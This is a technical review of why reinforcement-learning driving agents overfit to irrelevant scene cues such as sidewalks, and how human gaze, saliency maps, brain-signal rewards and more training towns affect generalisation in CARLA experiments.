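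For a version with a single time step, Song and colleagues derive the exact expected cost in new levels. When the weights start at zero and the irrelevant parts of the training levels don't overlap, their formula simplifies to

n/(2(m + 1)²) × (1 + nm/p)

where n is the length of the state, p the number of irrelevant numbers and m the number of training levels. With n = 10 and p = 1,000, one training level leaves a cost of about 1.26, a quarter of the cost of doing nothing, which is 5. Ten levels bring it down to about 0.05. Random starting weights with a variance of 1 would add about 75 to the one-level cost. With a variance of 1/1,010, closer to common practice in neural networks, they would add only 0.07, and the even split would be the main problem.

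In the full problem with many time steps, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, so quadrupling that number roughly doubled the gap. In the single-step formula, the gap does not grow this way. Song and colleagues conjecture that the full problem's more complicated cost function leads gradient descent to worse solutions.

### A constructed braking example

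The even split is easier to see in an invented driving task. A car has to brake for the vehicle ahead, and x is the force it needs, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The policy receives x as its vehicle signal and also k scene signals, such as the position of the kerb or the amount of sky in view. In the training town, every scene signal happens to equal x in every frame. The policy multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the results:

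b = w₀x + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ

Training minimises ½(b − x)², half the squared difference between the force applied and the force needed. The gradient for each weight is (b − x) times its signal. All the signals are equal, so the gradients are too, and weights that all start at zero stay equal. With k = 1, x = 1 and a step size of 0.25, both weights go from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and approach 0.5. In general, the error is zero when each weight is 1/(k + 1).

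In training, this policy brakes perfectly. In a new town where the scene signals are zero, only the vehicle signal contributes to braking, so the car brakes at 1/(k + 1) of the force it needs. The last column below assumes the car is travelling at 8 metres per second, should slow by 4 metres per second every second, and keeps braking at the reduced force.

| Scene signals | Weight on each signal | Force in the new town | Stopping distance |
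|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | All of what is needed | 8 m |
| k = 1 | 1/2 | Half | 16 m |
| k = 3 | 1/4 | A quarter | 32 m |

With k = 1, the policy has the same half-and-half split as the linear controller trained on one level. The k = 3 case shows why a large object in the image could matter. If a sidewalk covers three times as many pixels as the oncoming car, a linear policy that takes raw pixels as input in effect receives three scene signals and one vehicle signal.

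The strength of the scene signals matters as well as their number. Suppose there is one scene signal, twice as large as the vehicle signal, so z = 2x. The gradient for its weight is then also twice as large, and the weights end at 0.2 for the vehicle and 0.4 for the scene. The scene supplies 0.4 × 2, or 80% of the braking, and without it the car brakes at a fifth of the needed force.

Experiments with neural networks also show that features that predict the reward equally well can have unequal influence. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, then let them choose between pairs of objects. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour. In agents that trained on two goals in turn, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two goals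 shared a feature, the agents also learned less about the new feature. The cloned left-turn agents also trained in two stages, and a misleading cue from the first could have persisted after the second, although nobody has tested this.

### When the cues sometimes disagree

Two signals in a real town will rarely be identical. In the braking example, a single frame where they differ is enough in principle to show which one matters, but gradient descent may take very long to use that frame. Suppose that the vehicle signal and one scene signal have mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 0.99. The correct weights are now 1 for the vehicle and 0 for the scene, and training will eventually find them. But the error that both signals can reduce together shrinks 199 times as fast as the error that depends on their difference, so the weight on the scene can still be 0.48 when the training error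 has fallen by more than 99%.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) proved a similar result for models that choose between labels such as "cow" and "camel". It assumed that the animal's shape always determines the label, while the background usually agrees with it. Early in training, all the examples count about equally, so the model picks up the background in proportion to how often it agrees with the label. Later examples could correct this, but by then the model's errors are small and so are its updates. The background's share of the decision therefore falls only logarithmically with training time, so going from a thousand units of training time to a million would roughly halve it.

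They tested this by training neural networks on images with an added coloured line. In one set, the line was unrelated to the label. In another, they duplicated the images where line and label agreed until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained no new information about the objects, yet the network trained on them relied more on the line. A driving agent could likewise learn to rely more on the kerb if the kerb is in the right place for nine out of ten safe turns in its training town.

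Their second explanation is that a model can use the background for most examples and learn the few exceptions separately, which can take smaller weights than learning the right rule for everything. Gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, so it may arrive at this combination even when the right rule is available and works on every example.

Results about small weights don't automatically apply to reinforcement learning. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that a linear controller trained over several time steps need not end up with the smallest weights that solve the task, unlike linear regression that starts from zero. What the controller learns about unfamiliar starting states depends on the states it passes through in training. In one system they constructed, the state never leaves the directions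 it started in, and the controller learns nothing about the others. In another, the state cycles through every direction. In that system, with a state of five numbers and runs of 45 steps, the controller's error on unfamiliar starting states is at most 2.6% of the error of a controller that learned nothing about them.

The even split in the braking example still holds despite this objection as long as the signals are identical, because identical inputs get identical updates whatever the objective is. The split ends when the car reaches situations where the signals differ. An agent may create such situations itself by experimenting, for instance by pulling out early or braking late. The controller of Song and colleagues cannot, because within one level the irrelevant part of the observation is a fixed function of the state. Only another level, or for a driving agent perhaps another map, can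 separate the relevant part from the irrelevant one.

### Extra layers and width

Song and colleagues found that a larger controller relied less on the irrelevant part. They replaced the single matrix of weights with a product of several matrices, one per layer. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so the deeper controller can't compute anything the original couldn't. But the gap shrank as they added layers or widened a two-layer version, and the combined matrix became smaller by several standard measures. This is an example of implicit regularisation, in which the network's structure and gradient descent favour some solutions over others without any penalty in the training objective.

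The effect also appeared in neural networks, though less regularly. Song and colleagues gave the agent 30 relevant and 100 irrelevant numbers in standard simulated control tasks and trained it on ten levels. Extra layers helped it balance a pole, and wider layers helped a simulated swimmer. A deep stack of one type of layer did poorly on a running task even in training.

They also showed three image-processing networks only the irrelevant part, so the networks could do well only by memorising each level. On a version of the linear control problem, NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even 2. The networks that were worse at memorising from irrelevant features generalised better in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The larger IMPALA did best on new levels, followed by IMPALA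 and then NatureCNN.

Making a network larger does not by itself reliably reduce overfitting. Song and colleagues trained 16 large networks, most of them designed for classifying photographs, on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored 9 or 10 in training, but their test scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. Networks of the same family with 50, 101 and 152 layers had test scores of 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5. A network that applied attention directly to the pixels had the lowest test score, so an attention layer does not by itself protect against overfitting.

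### From the linear controller to a driving network

Policies that act identically in training earn the same reward, so reward gives no basis for choosing between them. This part of the argument carries over most directly because it is true of any network, and a driving network that receives thousands of pixels from a single town could learn many such policies. Results from Sonic and the image experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues also support the claim that gradient descent tends to keep an irrelevant cue that works, even in models that aren't linear.

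The fraction 1/(k + 1) does not carry over to deep networks. They start from random weights and combine their inputs in nonlinear ways, so there is no reason to expect them to rely on every input equally. A sidewalk in a new town also appears in a different place rather than vanishing, so the car could brake too much as easily as too little. The one-step example also leaves out that a car braking too gently can detect the closing gap and brake harder. The benefit of larger networks is uncertain for the left-turn agents as well. They used TD3, which learns from stored experience, and Song and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results on network size apply to such methods.

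The random starting weights could help explain why agents trained in the same town perform so differently in other towns. Five controllers with different starting weights can all be perfect in training and still act differently in a new level. The unguided left-turn agents fit this pattern, as their success rates varied more in Town 5 than in Town 1, but with only five agents this evidence is only suggestive.

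Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, later tried to weaken the link between reward and the exact position of things in the image. They added a layer that randomly swaps neighbouring positions in the network's internal picture of the scene during training, and tested it on 16 games with computer-generated levels. The gap between training and test reward shrank in 15 games, and by about 28% on average across all 16. Test reward rose in 13 games. In the other three, the gap shrank only because training reward fell by more than test reward did. The results fit the idea that agents overfit to where irrelevant things appear, but random disturbance can also improve generalisation for other reasons.

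A network could also learn to discard irrelevant features before choosing an action, but it would learn what to discard from the same training scenes. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) points out that the removal of information must itself generalise for the policy to generalise reliably. For example, a filter that removes the sidewalks of Town 1 may fail to remove those of Town 5.

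If reliance is usually shared between cues, as in the linear controller, the masking test for the left-turn agents may not give a clear result. An agent that depends partly on the sidewalk and partly on the cars would do somewhat worse when either is masked, but its success rate might not fall sharply. Recording how much masking changes the throttle in the same traffic would reveal partial reliance that a count of completed turns could miss.

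## Guiding the agent's attention with human gaze

Reward alone gives the agent no more reason to time its turns by the oncoming cars than by the sidewalk, so Zhuang and colleagues added a training signal based on where human drivers look. They recorded drivers' eye movements, trained a network to predict them, and used its predictions early in training to direct the agent's attention to the same places. In the unseen town, the gaze-guided agent completed 65% of its left turns, compared with 33% for the unguided agent. It is less certain how much of this improvement depended on human gaze.

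### From eye movements to a training signal

Twenty volunteers drove in CARLA with a steering wheel, pedals and a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes to within about one degree. Each drove six scenarios of about five minutes, which produced 600 minutes and 1.2 million frames in total. Many earlier gaze datasets came from people watching recorded drives on a screen, and people look at different things when they have no car to control.

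An agent in training gets into situations that none of the volunteers met, and recorded gaze would not cover these, so Zhuang and colleagues trained a small image-processing network to predict gaze from a segmentation image. Its target for each frame was the driver's gaze over the previous ten frames, about a third of a second, with each gaze point blurred by roughly one degree. The network also evens out differences between people, such as when one volunteer looked mainly at a roadside fence and another, in a similar scene, looked mainly at the car ahead.

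The predicted maps had a correlation of 0.46 with actual gaze, compared with 0.16 for a blob fixed at the centre of the image. The scores were nearly equal on another measure, the average value of the normalised map at the points where drivers looked (0.54 for the network and 0.52 for the blob). The network is clearly better than the blob at predicting the overall shape of human attention, but hardly better at predicting the exact points where drivers look.

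During training, the agent minimises a total loss with three parts:

L = L_RL + 0.05 × L_gaze + 0.1 × L_TTC

L_RL is the ordinary loss of the reinforcement-learning algorithm. L_TTC is the squared error in predicting the time to collision, which the unguided agent has as well. L_gaze is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Zhuang and colleagues do not print its formula, but the usual form for gaze maps is

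L_gaze = Σ hᵢ log(hᵢ / mᵢ)

where hᵢ is the predicted human attention on patch i and mᵢ is the machine attention. Suppose the human attention on an oncoming car, sidewalk and sky is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the agent's is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.86. If the agent's attention shifts to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it falls to about 0.09. In this form, the loss penalises overlooking what people look at more than looking at something extra.

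The gaze term acts on the attention weights, not on how later layers use the attention layer's output. It can still limit how much the agent relies on the sidewalk, because a patch with a small weight adds little to that output unless its value vector is very large. However, a large weight on the car does not ensure that the agent uses the car.

Guidance stops after the first 500 training steps, and the agent can then change its attention freely. The braking example for the linear controller suggests how such brief guidance could have a lasting effect. With one scene signal that always equals the vehicle signal, training from zero ends with a weight of 0.5 on each. Suppose guidance first raises the vehicle's weight to 0.8 and then stops. Training removes the remaining error of 0.2 by adding 0.1 to each weight, so they end at 0.9 and 0.1. Both policies brake perfectly in the training town,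 but where the scene signal is missing, the guided policy applies 90% of the needed force and the unguided one applies 50%.

### Success in the unseen towns

The left-turn results follow the same pattern as this example. In Town 1, the guided agent's success rate was 0.71 ± 0.21, identical to the unguided agent's. The two differed only in Town 5, where the guided agent scored 0.65 ± 0.27, so testing only in Town 1 would have shown no benefit in success rate. The guided agent did end training with a higher average reward. Since the left-turn success rates were equal, the higher reward can only have come from less time standing still, or from failing by stopping more often than by crashing.

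In car following, the guided agent scored 0.64 ± 0.33 in the training town and 0.62 ± 0.48 in the unseen one, a drop of 2 points. The unguided agent scored only 35% in training, so guidance apparently helped the agent learn the task itself. The small drop is therefore weaker evidence about overfitting here.

With only five seeds, these results are again uncertain. Welch's t-test comparing the guided and unguided agents on left turns in Town 5 gives p ≈ 0.2, with a 95% interval for the difference from −21 to 85 points. The evidence for the guided agent's lead over the cloned agent is stronger (p ≈ 0.04). In car following, the guided agent's lead over the unguided agent has p ≈ 0.18.

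The test with imperfect segmentation gives better evidence. When SegFormer supplied the labels instead of the simulator, the guided agent still completed 55% of left turns, against 14% for the unguided agent and 26% for the cloned one (p ≈ 0.03 and 0.02). In car following, it succeeded 57% of the time, and the other two agents each succeeded 17% of the time. The cloned agent had managed 46% with perfect labels, so the noise reduced its success rate far more than the guided agent's.

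Zhuang and colleagues also report that, during training, the guided agent reached the unguided agent's best reward 150% faster in the left turn and 270% faster in car following. If this means 2.5 and 3.7 times the speed, the guided agent needed about 40% and 27% as many training episodes. The gaze network takes only 5 milliseconds per image.

The choice of three input frames may have favoured the guided agent. Zhuang and colleagues chose this setting for all agents after comparing the guided agent's results with different numbers of frames. With one frame it completed only 32% of left turns, and with five frames 27%, no more than the unguided agent completed with three. The three-frame scores in this comparison are the guided agent's results from the unseen towns, so the researchers seem to have chosen the setting by how well it suited the guided agent in the final test. Another number of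 frames might have suited the unguided agent better.

### How human the guided attention was

In the left turn, the guided agent gave cars an even larger share of its attention than the human-attention model did, and in car following it gave them 24.6%. Its attention was also more concentrated than the unguided agent's. In the left turn, it covered the equivalent of about 12 of the 16 grid cells by the entropy measure, compared with 14.5 for the unguided agent.

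However, the guided agent's attention was only slightly more human-like. In the left turn, the correlation between machine attention and the human-attention model was 0.25 for the guided agent and 0.18 for the unguided one, and chance could easily produce that difference (p ≈ 0.2). In car following, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.24, a clearer difference (p ≈ 0.02). The train-to-test drop shrank most in the left turn, so if likeness to human gaze protected an agent in a new town, the left turn should also have shown the bigger change in attention.

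Zhuang and colleagues treat the agent's departure from human gaze as a success. They argue that guidance gives the agent a good starting point, and reward then filters out objects that people look at unnecessarily. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that attention to traffic helps the agent and human gaze is one of several ways to produce it.

### Four scenes with hidden road users

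Zhuang and colleagues compared different kinds of guidance in another set of scenarios, in which parked or waiting vehicles hide a pedestrian or an oncoming car. The scenarios come from a public benchmark, Drive in Occlusion Simulation (DOS), which has 25 cases of each. They trained on 5 cases and tested on the other 20, using three cameras and PPO instead of TD3, and left out the time-to-collision term.

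In DOS1, the agent can spot a pedestrian before cars hide them. In DOS2, the pedestrian isn't visible until late, so the agent has to slow down as a precaution. In DOS3, the agent also has to slow down at a junction, and in DOS4, it can see oncoming traffic through the gaps between other vehicles.

Two comparison agents had the same kind of attention loss but a different target, which was a random mask for one and a class activation map for the other. A class activation map highlights the image regions that most support a network's output and involves no human data. ReasonNet, the last system in the comparison, learned by imitation and uses laser ranging as well as cameras. It ranked first on one of CARLA's public leaderboards.

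| Agent | DOS1 | DOS2 | DOS3 | DOS4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze-guided | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.72 ± 0.14 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Activation-map-guided | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.15 | 0.83 ± 0.16 | 0.77 ± 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Random-guided | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.43 ± 0.40 | 0.72 ± 0.20 | 0.65 ± 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Unguided | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.59 ± 0.26 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.56 |
| ReasonNet | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.72 |

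Gaze helped most in DOS1, where it tripled the unguided agent's success rate. This is the study's strongest result for guidance and is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). The large benefit makes sense because success in DOS1 depends on noticing a small figure who is visible only briefly. In the other three scenarios, the gaze-guided agent led by 9 to 13 points, which could be noise.

Random masks did not help, so an attention loss does not work merely by adding a constraint to training. Activation maps worked almost as well as gaze, although the agent guided by them attended less like a human in all four scenarios, especially in DOS4. There, its divergence from the human-attention model was 4.92, compared with 3.67 for the gaze-guided agent, but its success rate was only 2 points lower.

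Zhuang and colleagues give no training scores for these scenarios, so the unguided agent's 21% in DOS1 may reflect either overfitting to five cases or a failure to learn them.

### Whether the guidance has to come from people

The near-tie is puzzling if the activation maps came from the agent itself. Zhuang and colleagues do not say where the maps came from, but they mention that using them roughly doubled the training time, which suggests that they recomputed the maps as the agent learned. Such a map shows what already influences the agent's output, whether or not it should. It could help by making attention more concentrated, but it could just as well strengthen an early reliance on the sidewalk, though it evidently did not do much harm in these scenes.

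The left turn and car following, the tasks with the measured drops, had no random or activation-map comparison, so it is unknown whether gaze was necessary for them. The simulator already labels every vehicle pixel, and training an agent with those pixels as the attention target instead of predicted gaze would settle much of the question. If that agent also kept its success rate in Town 5, attention to traffic would be enough, without an eye tracker.

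In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind on a robot arm. Their policy was trained by imitation and takes camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a cup on a plate. They added a divergence loss like the one above and varied its target. The success rates are averages over six tasks, with 100 trials each.

| Attention target | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
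| None | 59.5 |
| Equal attention everywhere | 49.5 |
| Centre of the image | 55.5 |
| Gaze predicted by an off-the-shelf network | 67.2 |
| Gaze recorded from the robot's operators | 73.5 |

Predicted gaze gave a little over half the gain of recorded gaze. The network that predicted it was built to estimate where people look in first-person video, so its predictions also depend on human data. The comparison is therefore between gaze in general and gaze for the task at hand, which gave about 6 points more. The poor results for the two uninformative targets are consistent with those for the random masks in the driving scenes.

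Pani and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on the weight of the loss. With recorded gaze, a weight of 0.001 raised success to 73.5%, but a weight of 0.01 gave 58.0%, slightly below the policy without guidance, and a weight of 10 gave 38.0%. People can notice things without looking straight at them, so a policy forced to copy gaze exactly may lose information it needs.

Over a larger set of 18 tasks, gaze guidance raised the robot's success rate from 55.8% to 66.8% in the familiar arrangement and from 40.3% to 50.3% when objects moved or changed appearance. It did not make the robot less sensitive to these changes, which lowered success by 15.5 points without gaze and 16.5 points with it. Better performance in new scenes can thus come from a general improvement, which is a different benefit from the one in the left turn.

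### Failures of the guided agent

Zhuang and colleagues show several failures. In one, the guided car-following agent avoids a collision on a straight road and then hits the lead car in a bend, with its attention fixed on the corner. They suggest that the agent may have been anticipating oncoming traffic.

Another possible explanation is that the gaze data came from volunteers who had to steer, whereas the agent controls only speed. Drivers look into a bend partly to steer through it. The edge of the road ahead matters much less to the agent than the car in front, so copying gaze may have given it a habit that was useful only to the volunteers. If so, guidance meant to prevent overfitting to non-vehicle objects introduced a new form of it. Training a gaze network on volunteers who used only the pedals could test this.

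The guided agent could attend to the right object and still make the wrong decision. In one left turn, it misjudged the space and accelerated into a car that had almost cleared the junction. In another, it stopped for a fast-approaching car and never completed the turn, which counts as a failure even without a collision.

In the study, human-like attention correlated significantly with reward in the left turn but not in car following. This is weak evidence that such attention causes success, because Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, found a similar link in agents trained without any guidance. They compared the saliency maps of agents learning six Atari games with a model of human gaze. Learning from reward raised the average correlation between the two from 0.17 to 0.32, and this similarity to human gaze correlated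 strongly with game score (about 0.8 on average). A driving agent that learns its task well for some other reason could likewise develop more human-like attention as a by-product.

### Gaze in imitation learning

Before the left-turn study, researchers had used gaze mostly in imitation learning, which trains a policy on demonstrations and includes methods such as behaviour cloning. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) distinguishes methods that penalise attention to places where people do not look, methods that mask or crop the image, and methods that train one network to predict both gaze and action.

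In an early use of gaze masks for driving, Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019) recorded 2.7 hours of gaze in CARLA's Town 1 and trained a network to predict it (*Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*). They then blacked out the parts of each image where the network predicted people would not look. A policy given only the remaining parts predicted the expert's controls nearly as well as one given the full image (an average error of 0.0168 against 0.0153). A mask fixed at the average gaze position more than doubled the error, to 0.0385, so the network was locating useful information that was not simply near the middle of the image.

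Their best policy received both the full and the masked image, and its error was 25.5% lower than with the full image alone. This policy also had a second image-processing branch, and they did not test a network that received the full image twice, so some of the gain may come from the larger network. All the errors measure differences from recorded controls, and none of these policies drove a car in the experiment. Makrigiorgos and colleagues proposed using gaze in reinforcement learning, and Zhuang and colleagues later tried it.

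Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, started from a policy that sometimes ran red lights, or set off from one when the oncoming traffic moved. Just before a light turned green, its saliency map was strongest on irrelevant places such as the base of the traffic light. They collected about 70 minutes of human driving with gaze and made two blurred copies of each image. In one they blurred what the driver had looked at, and in the other everything else. The added loss is

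max(‖φ(x) − φ(x_rest)‖² − ‖φ(x) − φ(x_gaze)‖² + α, 0)

where φ is the network's output, x is the original image, and x_gaze and x_rest are the copies with the gazed-at part and the rest blurred. It falls to zero once blurring the gazed-at part changes the output more than blurring the rest does, by a margin α. This trains the influence of an image region directly, and so avoids the problem that a network can attend to something without using it.

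The driving score, out of 100, rose from 7.01 to 7.81 when the policy trained further on human driving data alone, and to 9.61 when the training also used gaze. Overlap between the saliency maps and human gaze increased from 0.13 to 0.18. The gaze loss improved the score more than the extra demonstrations did, but a score below 10 is still very poor driving, and most of the saliency remained outside the areas where humans looked.

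Banayeeanzade and colleagues give a formal reason why gaze might help a cloned policy. They divide the scene into factors that determine the right action and factors that only accompany it, such as a dashboard brake light that is on whenever the expert brakes. If the expert's gaze depends only on the first kind, and the policy's action depends only on a map of that gaze, then changing the dashboard light cannot change the action. They acknowledge that both conditions fail in practice, because even experts get distracted and a policy needs to know more than where someone looked, for example whether the traffic light was red. They therefore use gaze as an additional loss and let the network keep other information.

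Their results in Atari games support the explanation. In one version of each game, they added a marker showing the previous action, so that a policy could predict the expert's next move by repeating the last one. The gaze loss improved scores over plain behaviour cloning by an average of 13.0% in the ordinary games and 27.1% in those with the marker. The larger gain with the marker is expected if the gaze loss reduces reliance on spurious correlations.

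The evidence from CARLA is weaker. Gaze data from 71 minutes of driving improved the cloned policy by 8.2% on the demonstration routes and 8.5% on unseen routes, a similar gain on both, as with the robot arm. In two of the Atari games, gaze for a fifth of the data was enough for reasonable performance, so less gaze may need to be recorded.

### Saliency from a vision-language model

In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) replaced gaze with the output of a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. They also used imitation learning, with the driving data of Banayeeanzade and colleagues but not the gaze recordings.

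The vision-language model takes 25 frames of each demonstration, summarises the task and its risks, and lists the objects that might appear. A separate detector finds and tracks those objects. The model then receives the expert's action and selects the objects that mattered for it. For instance, it should select a pedestrian on the road but not one walking along the sidewalk. Each selected object becomes a bright spot in a saliency map, and spots from the last few frames remain as fainter, wider blurs. Training penalises activity in the policy's image layers wherever the map is dark. The policy doesn't need any of these steps when driving.

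Gong and colleagues also added a spurious cue to the top of each image, using a red circle for braking and arrows for the steering direction, based on the previous action. The icons did not affect the traffic or the expert's driving. The driving scores, out of 100, were as follows.

| Policy | Seen routes | Unseen routes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 47.8 | 12.2 |
| With saliency maps | 62.4 | 30.2 |
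| With saliency maps, icons in the image | 44.7 | 26.8 |
| With maps from single frames only | 49.8 | 16.0 |

The cloned policy scored 36 points lower on unseen routes than on seen ones, and the guided policy scored 32 points lower. The guided policy kept 48% of its score and the cloned policy 26%, so by that measure the guided policy generalised considerably better, although both did badly on unseen routes. The icons still lowered the guided policy's score on seen routes by 18 points, so it had apparently not learned to ignore them, though it did better with them than any rival method.

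Most of the improvement depended on the fading spots from earlier frames. With maps that covered only the current frame, the policy was barely better than plain cloning. Knowing which objects matter was evidently not enough, perhaps because the detector misses objects in some frames or because a car that has just left view may still matter.

Gong and colleagues report that their maps beat the best gaze-based method by a little over 2 points on seen routes and a little under 2 on unseen ones. The standard errors are about 4 and 3 points, so it is safer to treat the results as a tie. Even a tie means that, on this benchmark, a model with no eye tracker was as useful as the drivers' own gaze. On the robot arm, recorded gaze had clearly beaten predicted gaze, but the network that predicted it was not designed around the task, whereas the vision-language model inferred the task and received the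 expert's action. Together, the two results suggest that guidance has to be specific to the task, and that people are a convenient source of it but not the only one.

The method's vision-language model judges importance only when the set of visible objects changes. If a pedestrian steps from the sidewalk into the road while the same objects remain in view, the map may still leave them out.

### Models that name what they look at

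Some recent driving systems write out their reasoning before they choose a path. In *Focus Drive*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) made such a system name one important object and point to its patch of the image before writing a plan and a series of positions for the car. The system learned first by imitating examples, then by reinforcement learning that rewarded avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress.

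Despite the name, the system was trained on recorded human gaze for a task separate from planning, predicting where drivers look. For planning, software proposed scenes and objects, and a human annotator chose the object and marked its position in 13.1% of the training scenes. Because the annotator deliberately judged which object was relevant, these labels avoid the stray glances in gaze data.

On recorded driving scenes, the system scored 88.9 out of 100 after learning from examples, compared with 87.6 for a version that reasoned only in text. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 91.1 and 90.2. Giving the position as text coordinates instead of a pointer to the patch produced 88.3 in the first stage, so about half of the small gain came from specifying a location in either form. The other cars in this test follow their recorded paths whatever the system does, and there is no comparison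 between familiar and new towns. A sensible choice of object also doesn't prove that the plan depends on it. A direct test would be to point the system at a different object and check whether the plan changes.

### Brain signals in the reward

Some of the left-turn researchers have since moved from studying eye movements to studying brain activity. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 20 people driving behind a car that braked without warning. These signals typically peak about 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event, and the peak was larger when the volunteers had to brake themselves than when software did it for them.

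A small network learned to predict from the scene images whether the peak would be strong, with 82% accuracy. The researchers then subtracted its prediction, a number between 0 and 1, from the agent's reward at every step. The agent still learns entirely by reinforcement, and nobody has to wear electrodes while it trains or drives. Unlike a gaze map, the signal marks demanding moments rather than places in the image. It could still affect attention, since Benabdelouahad and colleagues found that reward terms shift what a driving agent attends to.

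The agents trained and drove in the same pairs of towns as before. In the unseen town, the braking agent's driving score was 79 ± 31 with the brain-based reward and 16 ± 19 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). The left-turn agent's scores there were 57 ± 10 and 45 ± 19, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents trained with a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of video clips scored 66 ± 39 in braking and 49 ± 28 in the left turn. With five seeds, these scores are too close to those from the brain-based reward to tell the two rewards apart.

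The evidence that the brain-based reward changed the agent's attention is a set of images from three moments in one braking scene, in which attention stays on the lead car. The researchers report no scores from the training towns, so the better driving in new towns may come from less overfitting or simply from learning the task better. The predicted brain signal might also just indicate that the lead car is close and braking. Comparing the brain-based reward with a hand-written penalty for that situation would show whether the brain recordings added anything.

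## New towns: how far success falls and what more training maps do

Gaze guidance changes where the agent looks, but not the town it trains in. Another remedy is to train in more towns, so that cues peculiar to one town stop working. Researchers suggested this after the first CARLA experiments showed how badly agents trained in one town drove in another.

### One training town in 2017

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning agent with A3C, an actor-critic method in which copies of the agent drive in parallel and update one network. They used ten copies. The agent received its two latest camera frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, along with its speed, its distance to the goal, the damage from collisions and a command such as "turn left". It trained in Town 1 for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of driving. Its success rates, in percent, were as follows.

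| Task | Town 1, training weather | Town 2, training weather | Town 1, new weather | Town 2, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight drive | 89 | 74 | 86 | 68 |
| One turn | 34 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Navigation | 14 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Navigation in traffic | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The drops from Town 1 to Town 2 probably understate the problem, because the routes in Town 2 were about half as long. Straight drives averaged 200 metres in Town 1 and 100 metres in Town 2. If the agent had failed equally often per metre in both towns, its success rate on these drives would have risen to about 94% instead of falling to 74%.

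The number of test drives is unclear. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe 25 per combination of task, town and set of weather conditions, but 25 drives cannot produce a rate of 89%. They may have run 25 in each kind of weather, which would make 100 drives in training weather and 50 in new weather. If so, the drop from 7% to 2% could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17), but the other three drops in the new town are unlikely to be (p of about 0.01 or less). The agent did slightly better in Town 2 when the weather was also new, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

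On the harder tasks, new weather hurt the reinforcement learner about as much as a new town did. The success rate of the study's imitation-trained agent changed by at most 3 points on any task in new weather. The third system, a modular one that combined a segmentation network with a hand-written planner, had a higher success rate in new weather on all four tasks. The varied training weather could therefore explain the results of those two systems but not those of the reinforcement learner.

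Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest a different cause for the reinforcement learner. Unlike the imitation agent, it trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and without images that had been randomly blurred, brightened or otherwise altered. They also note that reinforcement learning is brittle and that a realistic simulator is too slow for extensive tuning, though these problems explain the agent's low scores in general better than its sensitivity to weather.

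These results aren't enough to determine which features caused the drops in success. New weather changes the light, clouds and puddles but not the roads, so the agent's drop in success in Town 1 suggests that it relies partly on appearance. It could be responding to the colour of the sky, reflections on the asphalt or something else. Town 2 also had a different layout, so even more features could be responsible there.

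### Later results in the same two towns

Within a few years, training in one town was enough for these four tasks. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained an agent only in Town 1 and the training weather. It scored perfectly on every task in new weather in both towns.

Their agent used larger images, a much larger network and about four times as many training steps. The researchers first trained the image-processing part of the network to predict labels from the simulator, such as the segmentation image, the state of the traffic light and the distance from the lane centre. They then froze that part and used the reward to train only the last layers. This limits what the reward can teach the network to detect in an image, but sidewalk was one of the labels, so the last layers could still have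 used it as a cue.

The frozen part showed a weakness on NoCrash, a harder benchmark. A version of the agent that had practised in all kinds of weather completed every drive on Town 1's empty roads in the benchmark's training weather. The version that had practised only in the training weather completed 36% of drives on those roads in new weather, and most of its failures were timeouts. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the network labelled sunlight reflected from the ground as a moving obstacle, so the agent braked and waited indefinitely.

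Unlike in the 2017 experiment, researchers identified the feature that caused this failure. The mistake was in recognition, because stopping would have been right if the obstacle had been real. An agent that recognises the sidewalk correctly but uses it to time a turn makes a different mistake, which better labels would not correct.

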